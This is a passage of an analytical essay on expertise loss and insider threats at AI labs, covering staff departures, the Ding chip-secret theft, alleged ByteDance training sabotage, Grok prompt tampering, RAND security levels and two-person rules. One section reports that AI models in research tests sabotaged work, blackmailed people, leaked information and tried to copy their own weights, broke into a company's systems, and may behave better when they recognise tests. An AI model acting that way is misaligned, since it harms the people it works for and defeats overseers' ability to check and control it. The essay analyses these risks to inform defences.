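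According to the journal, the problem arose because the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, and modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records would not have explained its role. Rehiring those workers might not have been enough to restore the process either.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the auditors' findings as proof of bad management rather than lost expertise, and the delay in opening the plant did match the delay to the warhead almost exactly. The two explanations are compatible, because lost know-how made practice time essential and poor management used up that time. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* criticised the use of the lost knowledge as an argument for designing new warheads. The damage was temporary, and by spring 2008, about a year after the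 alarm, the plant was producing good Fogbank.

### Measuring what one expert is worth to colleagues

Fogbank is a single case, and nobody can say what would have happened if the old staff had stayed. To measure the effect of losing a colleague, economists have studied sudden deaths. People often resign because their work is going badly, or because it is going well and a rival has made them an offer. A fatal accident is unrelated to how the work is going, so any later change in colleagues' output is easier to attribute to the loss.

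Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, selected for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists excluded the 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming and studied the other 112. They matched these scientists' coauthors with living stars' coauthors who were at a similar career stage and had published at a similar rate. They estimated the effect of a star's death as the change in output among the dead scientists' coauthors minus the change among the living stars' coauthors.

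After a star researcher died, coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss was modest for each coauthor, but the average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so their combined loss was roughly what two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the star's own work. Losses were larger for coauthors who worked on similar topics, but not for those whose star was well connected to the main funding agency. This suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's influence.

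The effect is larger for inventors. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records for all US patent inventors from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's premature death, co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. In a 2015 draft, Jaravel and colleagues based the comparison on 4,714 premature deaths, defined as deaths at age 60 or younger. The loss came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive together over time. If the same holds in an AI lab, an equally talented replacement would not restore the team's output at once, having not yet worked with the others.

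The two studies disagree on whether close and recent collaborators lose more than others. Among the scientists, they lost only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because the scientists' coauthors were mostly heads of separate laboratories, while inventors more often work side by side. The engineers who run a model's training are more like the inventors.

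Neither study measured short disruptions such as a stalled training run. Papers and patents appear slowly, and an average over many colleagues can hide a few experts whose loss stops everything for a month. Resignations also differ from the deaths these studies examined. People who resign usually give notice and can sometimes answer questions afterwards, but they can also take their knowledge to a competitor.

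Losing a star scientist may even benefit the field. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up study in which the star's collaborators published much less in the affected fields, but other scientists published 8% more. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers to the field, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star. The departure of a dominant research leader could similarly free a lab to try other ideas, even if it badly hurts the leader's own team.

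### Departures from AI labs

When several people leave together, they can take the team's shared experience with them. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who depended on their team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm with former collaborators became more productive.

A group of senior employees left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, and Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Chris Olah, also a co-founder, had led OpenAI's interpretability team, according to EA Crux Project, a wiki. He continued his line of research at Anthropic, while OpenAI published little on the subject until 2023. OpenAI's commercial work continued, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Outsiders can't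 tell whether GPT-4 would have arrived sooner if the group had stayed, or how much the remaining employees already knew.

OpenAI lost another group of safety researchers in 2024. In 2023, it had created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

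The separate team and its four-year programme therefore ended, although OpenAI continued to publish alignment research. That September, it released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. Leike moved to Anthropic to do similar work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the successor groups received. If Leike was right, the work already lacked support before the experts left, so losing their knowledge cannot explain everything that followed.

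At least six of the eleven people who started xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 had left by February 2026, three of them within a few weeks. One cited illness, and Musk said that a reorganisation had required parting with some people, so it is unclear how many chose to go. The earlier loss of three co-founders did not stop xAI from releasing Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Public information does not show which of the founders' skills the company still needed in 2026, or whether their deputies had learned them.

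Meta ran the largest recruiting campaign of 2025. In the middle of the year, it hired at least eight OpenAI researchers within weeks for its new superintelligence lab, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August is little evidence of how losing them affected the company, because most of the work on the model must have been finished before they left. Their departure might have done more harm to a project they would have started next, but outsiders would never hear of it.

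In 2026 many of the best-known moves were to Anthropic. The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate* reported that the company hired a laureate, a co-founder of OpenAI and a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator in nine weeks. The laureate, John Jumper, had spent nearly nine years at Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. One recruit was to start a group that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up the first stage of training. It is too early to say what their former employers have lost.

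### Why the labs kept releasing leading models

OpenAI's record is the best evidence that a frontier lab can lose senior people and stay competitive. It lost the founders of Anthropic, the leaders of its Superalignment team and a group of researchers who went to Meta, yet it remained at or near the front throughout. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's recent Astra model impressive and wrote that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter of 2026 relative to OpenAI and others. By then, Anthropic had had more than five years to benefit from the many people it gained from OpenAI.

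There are several likely reasons. OpenAI kept most of its engineers after each departure, could afford to hire more, and still had its code, data and chips. In some cases people had probably passed on their skills by working with colleagues before they left. Several labs also train similar models, so OpenAI could hire people who had gained much of the same experience elsewhere, whereas the NNSA had nobody else to hire who knew how to make Fogbank.

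The outcome can be different when most of a small team leaves. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff. Inflection had just released a model that it compared with GPT-4, but it stopped trying to build the most capable models and turned to selling services to businesses. A lack of money probably mattered as much as the loss of expertise, since the company had not found a profitable business. Still, OpenAI has never lost most of the people who run its training at once, so its resilience shows only that a large, rich lab can survive losing a few dozen senior people over several years.

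### Does safety work recover as well?

A lab finds out quickly if it can no longer train good models, because the next one disappoints customers, but it may not notice that its safety research has become worse. If a new team misses a dangerous behaviour that the previous team would have caught, the model ships on time and nothing seems wrong until the behaviour causes harm. Managers therefore have a weaker reason to replace a safety expert quickly, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether they have.

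Safety teams are also smaller. McAleese's 2025 count was 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI, so five resignations would remove a third of them. Replacements from outside would first have to learn the lab's own models.

Safety researchers who leave one lab often continue at another, as Olah and Leike did. The field kept most of their expertise, but OpenAI lost it. Users of OpenAI's models benefit from a method developed at Anthropic only if Anthropic publishes it and someone at OpenAI can apply it. Competition can also strain the teams that gain people. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, told the Journal that the company's work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

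The public record suggests that commercial development at OpenAI recovered from each departure, or hardly suffered. Safety research also continued, but no public measure shows whether it regained its former quality. Better evidence would include the number of safety staff before and after each departure, the safety team's share of computing power, and how long successors took to find and fix known kinds of fault.

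### Key people in Anthropic's prospectus

Control of a company can also depend on particular people. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 that the co-founders, who hold a majority of the general votes, will largely run the company indefinitely, but that a separate trust will take over once enough of them leave. Co-founder resignations could therefore change who controls Anthropic even if every engineer stayed.

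Anthropic also warned investors about its growing reliance on its own models, which "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan). Such warnings do not show how likely a loss is, because companies have legal reasons to list anything that could go wrong.

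## Insider threat: harm by people with authorised access

Experts can also harm a lab while still working there. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access does harm, on purpose or by mistake. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, finds the same two elements, access and harm, in US government rules. Those rules cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" and count a special understanding of an organisation as a form of access. By that standard, a lab's few specialists in a critical system have more access than their passwords give them. They know where the system is weak, and few colleagues could tell if they were misusing it.

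Insiders can commit theft by copying something valuable, such as model weights or chip designs, for use elsewhere. They can commit sabotage by deliberately damaging or stopping other people's work. They can also make unauthorised changes to a live system, perhaps with good intentions, without the approval the company requires. Even someone who follows every rule can make an honest mistake. Outsiders sometimes become insiders before they attack, as the XZ Utils attacker did by volunteering to help.

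Whistleblowing is not an insider threat, even though it uses authorised access and the employer may well call the result harm. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, and the law protects some of these reports. Resigning is not an insider threat either, even if it stalls a project, because employees are free to use their general skills elsewhere. The boundary is less clear when departing employees remember trade secrets. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out that a model's architecture, the structure its designers choose before training, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer".

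### Theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He later circulated a document there that mentioned experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

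Google had many of the usual safeguards. It restricted these files to employees whose duties involved them, logged transfers out of its network, and had analysts look for suspicious patterns, such as a login far from where the employee had just scanned a badge. But Ding's duties involved the files, and nothing in the indictment suggests that he needed anyone else's approval to copy them.

Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its existing logs of his activity, whose significance nobody had recognised, and found the year of uploads, the earliest of which was 19 months old.

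Security camera footage also showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague, who said Ding had asked for this, was doing him a favour rather than acting as a check on him.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

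The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is pursuing his own appeal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

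The restitution is a poor measure of the harm. A competitor able to build Google's platform from the files would have saved far more than $190,000. But much of this work relies on tacit knowledge, so it is quite possible that a competitor could not have built the platform and would have gained almost nothing.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

Sabotage can be harder to recognise than theft because training runs often fail even when nobody has tampered with them. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. It alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The company sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and demanded a public apology, according to TechNode (2024).

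The amount of damage Tian did is still in dispute. Fortune (2024) reported social media posts that put it at up to $10 million. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said the interference had affected only one team's internal research, not its main models. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, a court of first instance treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) and forfeit his internship pay. ByteDance has appealed.

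In October 2026 Tian said on a podcast that a new intern had been stopping other people's programs and that the team's leader had not intervened. He said he had retaliated by stopping or freezing the intern's programs about five times in ten days. He called this "simple justice", though he also apologised to the company and accepted the court's award.

Former colleagues replied the next day with a much longer list of accusations. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), they said the trouble had lasted four months and had disrupted a research project that used about a hundred chips and a strategically important video model. The outlet checked the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. This makes it likely that the list came from people who were there, but it does not prove the accusations.

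The colleagues say that searching for the cause also took a lot of staff time. Training runs failed unpredictably, and the same code would work one day and not the next. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault and made no breakthrough until 30 July, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), which stresses that these are one side's claims. If they are true, a single intern kept some of the company's scarcest specialists busy for months, because only people who understand training well can tell sabotage from bad luck.

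Even the mildest version of events is bad for ByteDance, because Tian admits that he could stop a colleague's training run without anyone's approval. If he is right about the newcomer, at least two interns could do this.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the company places before each conversation. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change millions of answers and takes no skill in machine learning.

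In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering at xAI, said an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects.

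xAI said that the May change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. In February one person had been enough to change what the chatbot told the public. Three months later xAI had a review process, but one person could evidently still get around it.

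In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the problem to an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI did not accuse anyone of acting without permission, so this looks like an honest mistake. A second approver can stop an employee from making unauthorised changes, but may make the same misjudgement about what a change will do, so better review would not have prevented every failure.

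All these explanations come from xAI, which had an obvious reason to blame one unnamed employee. Outsiders could not check who made the changes in February and May, or whether someone senior had asked for them. If someone with the authority to decide had asked, the changes would have been company policy, not an insider threat. Publishing the prompts was probably the most useful of the three promises, because it lets outsiders see some changes for themselves.

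### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the best-known public guide to protecting model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights. Most had already worked in real attacks on other digital systems, and RAND kept the rest because experts thought them likely or knew of cases that were not public. The methods include stolen passwords, supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and traditional spying, such as bribing or threatening an employee or getting an agent hired. The experts then estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

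RAND used those estimates to define five security levels. A lab reaches a level if it could probably stop the attackers in that row.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
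| 4 | Leading state agencies in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A disgruntled employee with no budget ranks alongside a well-funded gang because the employee already has access that the gang might need months to gain. Insiders also matter at levels 4 and 5 because a state can recruit one.

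RAND advised labs to keep model weights on a small number of closely watched systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. Most people who work with the weights only need to run the model or measure something about it, and they can do that through an interface that makes copying hard.

Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so a lab can also slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the lab lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 200 days to take it. Such a limit doesn't protect an architecture or a training technique that fits in a few pages. RAND addressed this problem in a separate 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

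Outsiders with authorised access may pose as much risk as employees. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Neither seems to have required a break-in. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

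The report covers only the theft of weights, so a lab could reach level 5 and remain open to a rogue edit like those at xAI or to sabotage like that alleged at ByteDance, since someone can ruin a training run without stealing the weights.

Public estimates of the labs' security levels are rough. In 2024 RAND thought sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and it judged level 5 not yet possible. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, put its fictional leading American lab at level 2 and had it working towards level 3. This was an informed guess, and it is now more than a year old. Ding's uploads suggest that in 2022 and 2023 Google fell short of level 3 in protecting its chip and software designs, though it may have protected its weights better.

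### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

Anthropic's public Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied the precautions for each model to how dangerous its abilities were. The policy's ASL-3 security standard committed the company to protect model weights against criminals, corporate spies and its own employees, but not against states that targeted it specifically. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this commitment to exclude "sophisticated insiders", roughly, people with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

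Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, objected that the company had weakened its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had such access, but Greenblatt suspected that a large share of them might have it, since anyone who handles weights other than through a restricted interface might qualify.

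The exclusion is defensible. Perhaps no company can promise to stop a trusted engineer who knows its systems well, and admitting this is better than making a promise it can't keep. Anthropic also kept its precautions against such people. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on the flow of outgoing data and a requirement that a second person approve any access to the weights.

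Even so, it is hard to accept that the change was "minor". Ding's job required access to what he took, and the new wording leaves out employees like him. RAND's level 3 explicitly includes insiders, so a lab could meet the amended standard without reaching that level. The excluded employees probably also include many of the people a lab would find hardest to replace. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing how many people the exclusion covered.

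In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. This would cover the engineers whom the 2025 wording left out. However, Anthropic presents these as goals, not firm commitments, so missing one would not by itself oblige it to stop anything.

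### Should companies treat AI models as insiders?

A model working as an agent may read confidential files, change code and run commands for hours, which is more access than many employees have. Apollo Research argues that organisations should therefore manage such models as insiders. Its memorandum is about the US government, where some models run on classified networks. GenAI.mil, a military platform for AI tools, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Many official rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes for detecting careless or disloyal staff may not cover a model with the same access.

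Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument to businesses in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he said a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

The comparison between AI models and human insiders works well for access. A company can give a model only the permissions a task requires, log what it does and withdraw the permissions afterwards, as it should for an employee. The company need not first decide whether a model has intentions, because the official definition of insider threat includes unwitting harm.

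Apollo notes that models in research settings have sabotaged work, blackmailed people, leaked information and tried to copy their own weights. It acknowledges that models may not behave this way in ordinary use, since the tests were designed to provoke such behaviour. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is stronger evidence because the victim was a real company. But Apollo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because at least two differences affect how a company should respond.

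Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose a lab gives access to 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year. On average, one of them will. If they act independently, the chance that ten or more will is roughly one in nine million. Now suppose the lab instead gives access to 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden flaw that leads to misuse. The average is still one, but almost always no copy misuses its access, and in the remaining case all 1,000 may do so together. Requiring two insiders to approve a sensitive action gives little protection if both are copies of the same model.

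Shared faults also have advantages, because what testers learn about a model applies to every copy, and a single repair can remove a flaw from all of them. Testers can also put a model through a thousand staged temptations, which no employer can do with an engineer before hiring them. However, a model may recognise such tests and behave better than usual, and Apollo has warned that this can undermine security assessments.

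The other difference is deterrence. Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. That did not stop him, but the threat of prison or of losing a career presumably stops many others. A model has no savings, reputation or liberty to lose. Developers can train it to avoid bad behaviour, but the training may not work, and they cannot fall back on the threat of punishment, which can restrain even an employee who wants to steal. The law can still give the people who deploy a model a reason to limit its access, but they may not know what it is about to do.

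Apollo wants the government to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and add controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. Realistic testing would bring work to testers like Apollo, but it is sensible anyway. The added controls matter most because they do not depend on judging the model's character correctly. A company can also cut off a model within seconds, without a notice period or a lawsuit, if its staff can do without the model's work.

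## Fewer people with access, or more people who can take over

The simplest way for a lab to protect against insider threats is to give fewer people access, but the lab then depends more on each person who has it. If three engineers can handle the model weights instead of a hundred, a spy has fewer people to bribe and the security staff have fewer to watch. But if two of the three resign, the third must do all the work with no qualified colleague to check it.

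### A simple model of betrayal

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of betraying the lab in a given year, whatever the others do. The 1% is illustrative. With n people, the chance that at least one betrays the lab that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three people, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must approve each sensitive action, so a single traitor cannot carry one out. The chance that at least two of n people turn traitor in the same year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.4% for ten people. However, the lab needs at least two people to stay. The last column of the table assumes, like the earlier model of departures, that each person has a 20% chance of leaving within the year.

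| People with access | At least one betrays | At least two betray | Fewer than two stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | almost 0% |

With two people, the rule protects very well against betrayal, but the lab ends up unable to act in more than a third of years. With five, both risks are below 1%. Even with ten, the risk of betrayal is lower than with one person working alone (0.4% compared with 1%). On these assumptions, a lab can give more people access and be safer, as long as nobody can use the access alone.

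### Why two people may fail together

The 0.4% figure is based on the assumption that people turn traitor independently. This makes it too high in one way, because two traitors may not know about each other, and one who looks for a partner may approach someone who reports them. But the figure could also be far too low.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database of crimes in which about 10% involved several insiders working together. If 10% of betrayals at the lab were also conspiracies, the yearly risk with ten people would be about 1%, more than double the model's figure.

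Honest people can come under the same pressure. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, the vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced them to help steal £26 million, according to Bunn and Sagan. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted.

The most ordinary failure is that an approver stops checking. If an approver passes one request in ten without reading it, a traitor who can make seven attempts has a better than even chance of success, provided the refused requests look like innocent mistakes. Guards at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, had grown used to false alarms, which were ten times as frequent with a new detection system as with the old one. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences and hammered on a storage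 building before anyone checked.

More approvers may not solve this. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because people do less when they expect others to act. In one of Sagan's examples, each extra guard made every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so a force of six was useless.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that this collapse came from the formula. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, six guards protect a site better than one or two. Bunn knew of no public data on how strong the effect really is. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* and reproduced two of the three problems Sagan had described, but the simulation started from Sagan's own hypotheses,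 so it cannot settle the question. Bunn also noted that a very small group may be unable to run a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

### How nuclear forces apply the rule

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) explains the two-person rule in detail, although *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction. Under the 2013 instruction, units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong act promptly, so a colleague who merely watches does not count. Giving one person alone the opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if no tampering occurs.

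Other details make collusion and carelessness harder. Whoever controls entry to a zone cannot act as the second person for someone inside it, and two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. Missile silo crews must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Staff may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon.

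Everyone on such a team must also pass continuing checks. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists criteria including technical proficiency, emotional stability, sound judgement and a positive attitude towards nuclear duty. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), members let officials review their medical, police and credit records and must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability. Officials can suspend someone during illness or stress without starting to remove them permanently.

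These checks work only if managers act on what they learn. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had openly defended suicide bombing for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why his superiors had done nothing, including that the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. A lab would have a similar reason to overlook warning signs in the only engineer who could repair its training software.

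### What carries over to AI labs

The two-person rule suits model weights well because staff seldom need to copy or move a complete set, so a second person has time to examine each request. Software can also block the weights' release until both people approve. But if the second person mistakenly approves a theft, the lab cannot recall the stolen copy.

Training settings are harder to protect with a two-person rule, because engineers change them often and the second person must be able to tell a harmful change from a sensible one. If only one engineer understands a component, the second approval is a formality. To work, the rule needs at least two experts in each critical component, and a third to cover absences.

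Almost anyone can judge a new sentence in the instructions of a chatbot already in use, but a change to its safety filters may need a specialist. Releasing a change or restarting a model should require two people. One person should be able to stop a model or go back to an earlier version, because otherwise a fault could continue all night while the engineer on duty looks for a colleague.

Military-style checks on medical and credit records would be hard to justify for most lab employees and might drive some away. Labs could more easily copy the practice of suspending people temporarily and without blame, but this, like the two-person rule, requires spare experts, because someone else must be able to do the suspended person's job.

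Neither measure does much to stop people from passing on techniques they remember.

### Dividing up what people know

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines how algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, could be stolen. The researchers consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person, and interviewed eight experts individually. They identified 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Workshop participants considered such human weaknesses the most serious threat.

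The study sets out five security levels, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights. The levels are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing information and access so that few people have all of it. An appendix illustrates this with a fictional lab that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, chooses training data and needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

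| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full method | The full method |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's files |
| 3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary without the key techniques, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert | The edited summary and her own team's files |
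| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark identifying her copy | As at level 3, but the lab can trace a leaked copy |
| 5 | An office passes on her request, because she doesn't know who works on the method, and two people hand over the summary on a storage device | As at level 4, with no network link to the other team |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to impose little burden and the third to cause noticeable inconvenience. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works. At level 4, staff would need approval for some foreign travel and, if they handled the most sensitive insights, would have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At level 5, they would work on insights only at secure sites, might have to live there, and could belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments. A lab might need government help to do all this.

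The experts largely agreed that strong protection was necessary against the most capable attackers and that it was expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worth the expense, which the study doesn't estimate. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how thieves work than about how much protection would hinder research.

It also deals mainly with keeping secrets rather than keeping systems running. At level 5 the restrictions allow no exceptions, even during an outage, when a lab may need help from someone outside the compartment. If the team that developed the cheaper method left together, Dr. Chen's summary would not help her rebuild it.

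One level 4 measure would serve both aims. It requires people with powerful access to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a stand-in may discover any misuse. If the stand-in does the real work, the lab also gains someone who can take over. The lab could apply the same idea within each compartment by training several people thoroughly while keeping everyone else out.

A lab should also be selective about what it restricts. Stanford News (2017) reported a warning that making more information secret can backfire, because more people then need clearance and vetting becomes less reliable. In 2014, 5.1 million Americans had security clearances.

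### When secrecy protects the leaders

Compartments can hide misconduct as well as trade secrets. Suppose a lab's executives told a small team to make a model secretly favour the executives. Staff outside the compartment would see at most an edited summary. If each person able to see the change had a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 89% with ten people but only 49% with three.

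Some of RAND's proposed tools would make reporting riskier too. A mark that lets a company trace a document copied by a spy also lets it trace one that an employee gives to a regulator. The study calls for whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but this doesn't help employees report problems that access limits keep them from seeing.

Warnings can get lost even when nobody is hiding anything. Before the Fort Hood shooting, two offices of an FBI-led counter-terrorism group had information about Hasan's messages to a foreign extremist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring the messages, but neither was.

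Defenders of compartments can answer that people can be given enough access to check the work without being able to do it. Inspectors could read logs, test models and question staff in every compartment without being able to copy the weights or change the training. The Air Force similarly separates duties by barring entry controllers from teaming up with people inside a zone. At level 4, the RAND study already includes an independent assessment of each compartment, but the assessors look for security gaps rather than misconduct by the people who run it.

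Inspectors add some risk. If a lab with ten builders brought in five inspectors, the chance that at least one insider would betray it in a year would rise from 9.6% to 14% in the simple model, although an inspector who cannot copy the weights can do less damage. Inspectors would also need scarce expertise. The larger difficulty is keeping them independent. If executives can dismiss the inspectors or decide what they see, the inspectors may get the same kind of edited summary as Dr. Chen.

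## Staff leverage over what AI companies do

Staff leverage is employees' ability to change a company's decisions because the company needs their work. Executives who can easily dismiss an inspector may find it much harder to do without the engineers who keep their models running. Leverage differs from persuasion, since executives may give in while still believing their staff are wrong. It also differs from formal authority, since it depends on what would happen if people left or stopped working.

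### Where leverage comes from

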